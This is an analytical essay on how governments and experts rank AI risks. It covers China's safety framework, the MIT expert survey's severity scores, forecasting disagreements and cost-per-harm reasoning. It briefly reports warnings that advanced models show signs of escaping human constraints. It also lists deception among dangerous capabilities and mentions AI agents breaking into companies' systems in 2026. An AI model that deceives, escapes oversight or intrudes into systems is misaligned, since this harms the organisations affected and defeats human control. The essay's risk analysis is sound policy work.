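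The order in which China turns risks into rules is a better guide to its priorities than where those risks appear in the framework. Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They did not expect this to change. The framework itself lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI to interfere in a country's social system. Labelling AI-generated content helps people recognise fraud, but it can also help a government trace what its critics publish.

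There is good evidence, though, that concern about catastrophe has grown. The preface to version 3.0 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether its development could outpace humans' ability to control it. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

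The two views are compatible, because one describes the rules China already enforces and the other covers the dangers its officials increasingly discuss. Version 3.0 still calls innovation the "first priority", so a measure that slowed Chinese developers would face strong opposition. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If those standards require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and prove they can shut a model down, concern about catastrophe will have begun to affect what companies must do.

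## How experts rank AI risks and why they disagree

China's five-level grading leaves out how likely a harm is, as did nearly all the American sector assessments. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland tried to estimate likelihood by surveying 272 specialists from 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers for 24 kinds of risk from MIT's AI Risk Repository.

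### Three rounds of estimates

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. The team recruited participants from a database it had compiled, through colleagues and professional networks, and through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Each participant needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk.

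Participants estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of participants per risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the study, asked them to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was from 2025 to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

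The scale covers ten areas of harm, and participants had to use the highest level reached in any area. The top level, catastrophic, could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, several countries without power, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a severity score from 1 to 5 by weighting each level of harm by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm scores 2.55.

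### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Under business as usual, the average estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
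| Competitive dynamics, a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The choice of measure matters more. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports a 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, well above the figure for false information. Environmental harm is still outside the top five because the severity score also counts the middle levels.

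Participants expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the severity of every risk. Even so, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half and the estimate for environmental harm by less than a third, so participants apparently thought competition would be easier to restrain than electricity demand. But the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

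The researchers also let everyone choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

### Who is exposed and who should act

Participants rated both people who use AI and people affected by somebody else's AI, such as job applicants, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant disagreed about developers, comparing them to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another held the organisations that deploy AI mainly responsible for privacy, because they decide what data to send to a model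 and how long to keep it.

The responsibility rating combines whether somebody ought to act, whether they can, and how far they contribute to the harm. A government needs to separate these questions. For example, Britain has a clear duty to protect its hospitals from a foreign model, but is much less able to change the model.

Survey participants rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The survey put utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport, so an energy ministry can't tell from the result how participants would have rated the electricity grid.

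The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, since a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. This is a reasonable economic argument, but the survey did not test it. Participants judged who was responsible, not whether regulation would work.

### One threshold for deaths and money

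On the MIT scale, the catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which in effect equates one death with $100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an example from a different scale, in which 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in damage. That is $2.2 million per death, 22 times the MIT figure.

Economic losses can therefore reach the MIT threshold much more easily than deaths can. If two million people each lost a $50,000 salary for one year, the loss would total $100 billion. That would seriously damage any economy, but hardly anyone would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

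The survey question also didn't specify whether the losses had to come from one event or could build up over five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected these losses to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progressed slowly. At that rate, losses in the United States alone would pass $100 billion over five years, although AI would cause only part of them.

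Some participants were unsure what to compare the harm with. One described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain patients, who then wait longer for transplants and may die. The alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients might not get. It is unclear whether to count all the deaths caused by the formula, or only those the likely alternative would have prevented.

The same probability can refer to very different harms. Participants gave weapons and environmental harm the same 12% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigations, but the two may not be equally dangerous, because one participant may have imagined a pandemic and another the cost of repairing damage. A health ministry would need separate estimates of deaths and financial losses.

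### Selection, averages and group revision

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 people to the MIT survey through channels they could track, and 163 completed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of this selection. The audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The questions and dates also differed, so selection explains only part of the gap. The MIT participants had to be specialists, but some had nominated themselves, and each estimated severity only for risks in their own field, which may especially worry them.

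The choice of average also matters. The median answer in that 2023 survey was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Saeri and colleagues report means, so their "at least 10%" doesn't show that most participants thought the risk was that high. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8%. The researchers also found that participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

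Another panel gave lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. The MIT participants gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths. They could also count harm to democracy or privacy, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason for caution. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means a 20% estimate in their study could be 2% elsewhere.

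It is hard to know whose risk estimates to trust. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers know the subject and "superforecasters" have a record of accurate predictions, but there is no evidence for how much weight to give each group. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that meaningful estimates need people who understand both AI development and a field such as biology, and that such people are very rare. AI models may ease the shortage. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but a good record on ordinary questions does not prove that a model can predict unprecedented disasters.

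Revising estimates as a group can improve them if somebody misread a definition, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues. But people may also move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's. And 58 people left before the end. If they disagreed with the majority, those who stayed would look more united than the original panel. The researchers have published their data, which should help others check for this.

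The final round also took place before AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026 and before the EU could enforce its rules on developers. The "business as usual" scenario is therefore out of date, and these changes could raise or lower the estimates.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

Adding up 18 risks at 10% each gives 180%, which can't be the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the 18 were independent, that chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the other catastrophes occurred only together with the most likely one, it would be 21.5%, the probability of that one alone. The actual chance could be almost anywhere above 21.5%, because the researchers didn't ask how the risks are connected. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures.

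The categories overlap heavily. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and a criminal uses it to cut off electricity in several countries. The blackout could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics is also a cause rather than a harm, so ranking it against cyberattacks means comparing a cause with one of its possible effects. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

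### From the largest risk to the best measure

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking reflects only perceived danger. They didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A finance ministry needs to know how much harm each pound would prevent, and ranking the risks on that basis can reverse their order.

In this invented example, an AI-assisted pandemic has a 2% chance of happening within five years and would cause £1 trillion of harm, including a monetary value for deaths. Its expected harm is £20 billion. Criminals who use AI to clone people's voices will steal £5 billion over the same period.

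| | AI-assisted pandemic | Voice-cloning fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | £20 billion | £5 billion |
| Proposed measure | Screen orders for dangerous DNA | Delay first payments to a new account by a day |
| Cost | £400 million | £50 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 1% | 20% |
| Expected harm prevented | £200 million | £1 billion |
| Harm prevented per pound | 50p | £20 |

The pandemic is four times as large a risk, but the government should fund the payment delay first because, on these numbers, the screening costs more than it saves.

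The result depends on how well the screening works and how likely a pandemic is. If the screening prevented 10% of the expected harm instead of 1%, it would save £2 billion. It would still save less per pound than the payment delay but twice as much in total, so a government with £450 million should pay for both. But if the experts had overestimated the chance of a pandemic tenfold, this better screening would save only £200 million and would not be worth its cost.

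Officials can ask experts a narrower question than "How dangerous is AI?", such as whether screening DNA orders would prevent at least 2% of the expected harm, the point at which the screening pays for itself. A specialist in these orders may be able to answer that fairly well without any view on superintelligence. Risk rankings still help officials decide where to look for measures.

### Present harms or catastrophes first

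Some people want governments to concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, while others put possible catastrophes first. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with preventing risks from AI's capabilities. Researchers in both fields were concerned about weak governance and systems that nobody can interpret.

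Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 attacked the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show that, because a paper on a biased hiring tool may have no reason to mention biological weapons.

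Experts disagree partly about facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. Experts who prioritise present harms can point to actual victims, whereas forecasts of catastrophe rest on judgements that nobody can yet check. Those who prioritise catastrophic risks can reply that an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to point to, and that the 2026 break-ins by AI agents are early evidence. New evidence could narrow this disagreement. The institute had both groups look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds, and a government could choose which tests to fund in the same way.

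People who agree on every probability may still disagree about values, which more data on AI won't settle. One view is that discrimination wrongs people who are often already disadvantaged, and that a state has a duty to stop it however small the total harm. The opposing view is that a catastrophe would harm those same people, probably more than others because they have the least protection, along with millions more. The MIT severity scale also relies on value judgements, since it puts "apartheid-like conditions" on the same level as up to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

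People also disagree about time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's human experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A minister planning for five years may prefer to tackle fraud and biased decisions, which one MIT participant described as "unfolding right now". But a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so even a 0.3% chance means an expected loss of over 2.4 million lives. The strongest objection is that such a small probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and that multiplying guesses by enormous numbers can justify almost any spending. Defenders of long-term planning can reply that some preparations take decades, so waiting for a better estimate may mean starting too late. Short-term and long-term concerns also overlap if smaller harms can build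 up into a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh has argued elsewhere.

The remaining disagreement is about what a government can change. Its courts and regulators can already make a bank correct a biased lending system, but it may have no influence over a laboratory abroad. This is a good reason to act on present harms, but governments can also guard against catastrophes with domestic measures, such as stockpiling vaccines and checking DNA orders. Unlike a rejected borrower, the victims of a disaster that nobody survives cannot be compensated afterwards.

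Some measures serve both sides. For example, giving outside researchers access to a model lets one team test it for bias and another test whether it helps with weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems like this one, without expecting the two communities to agree on values. When money can go to only one side, for example to audit a welfare algorithm or to stockpile masks, ministers should explain what their choice depends on, including what evidence would change it if it rests on a forecast. Parliament is a better place than an expert panel to settle a choice that depends on values.
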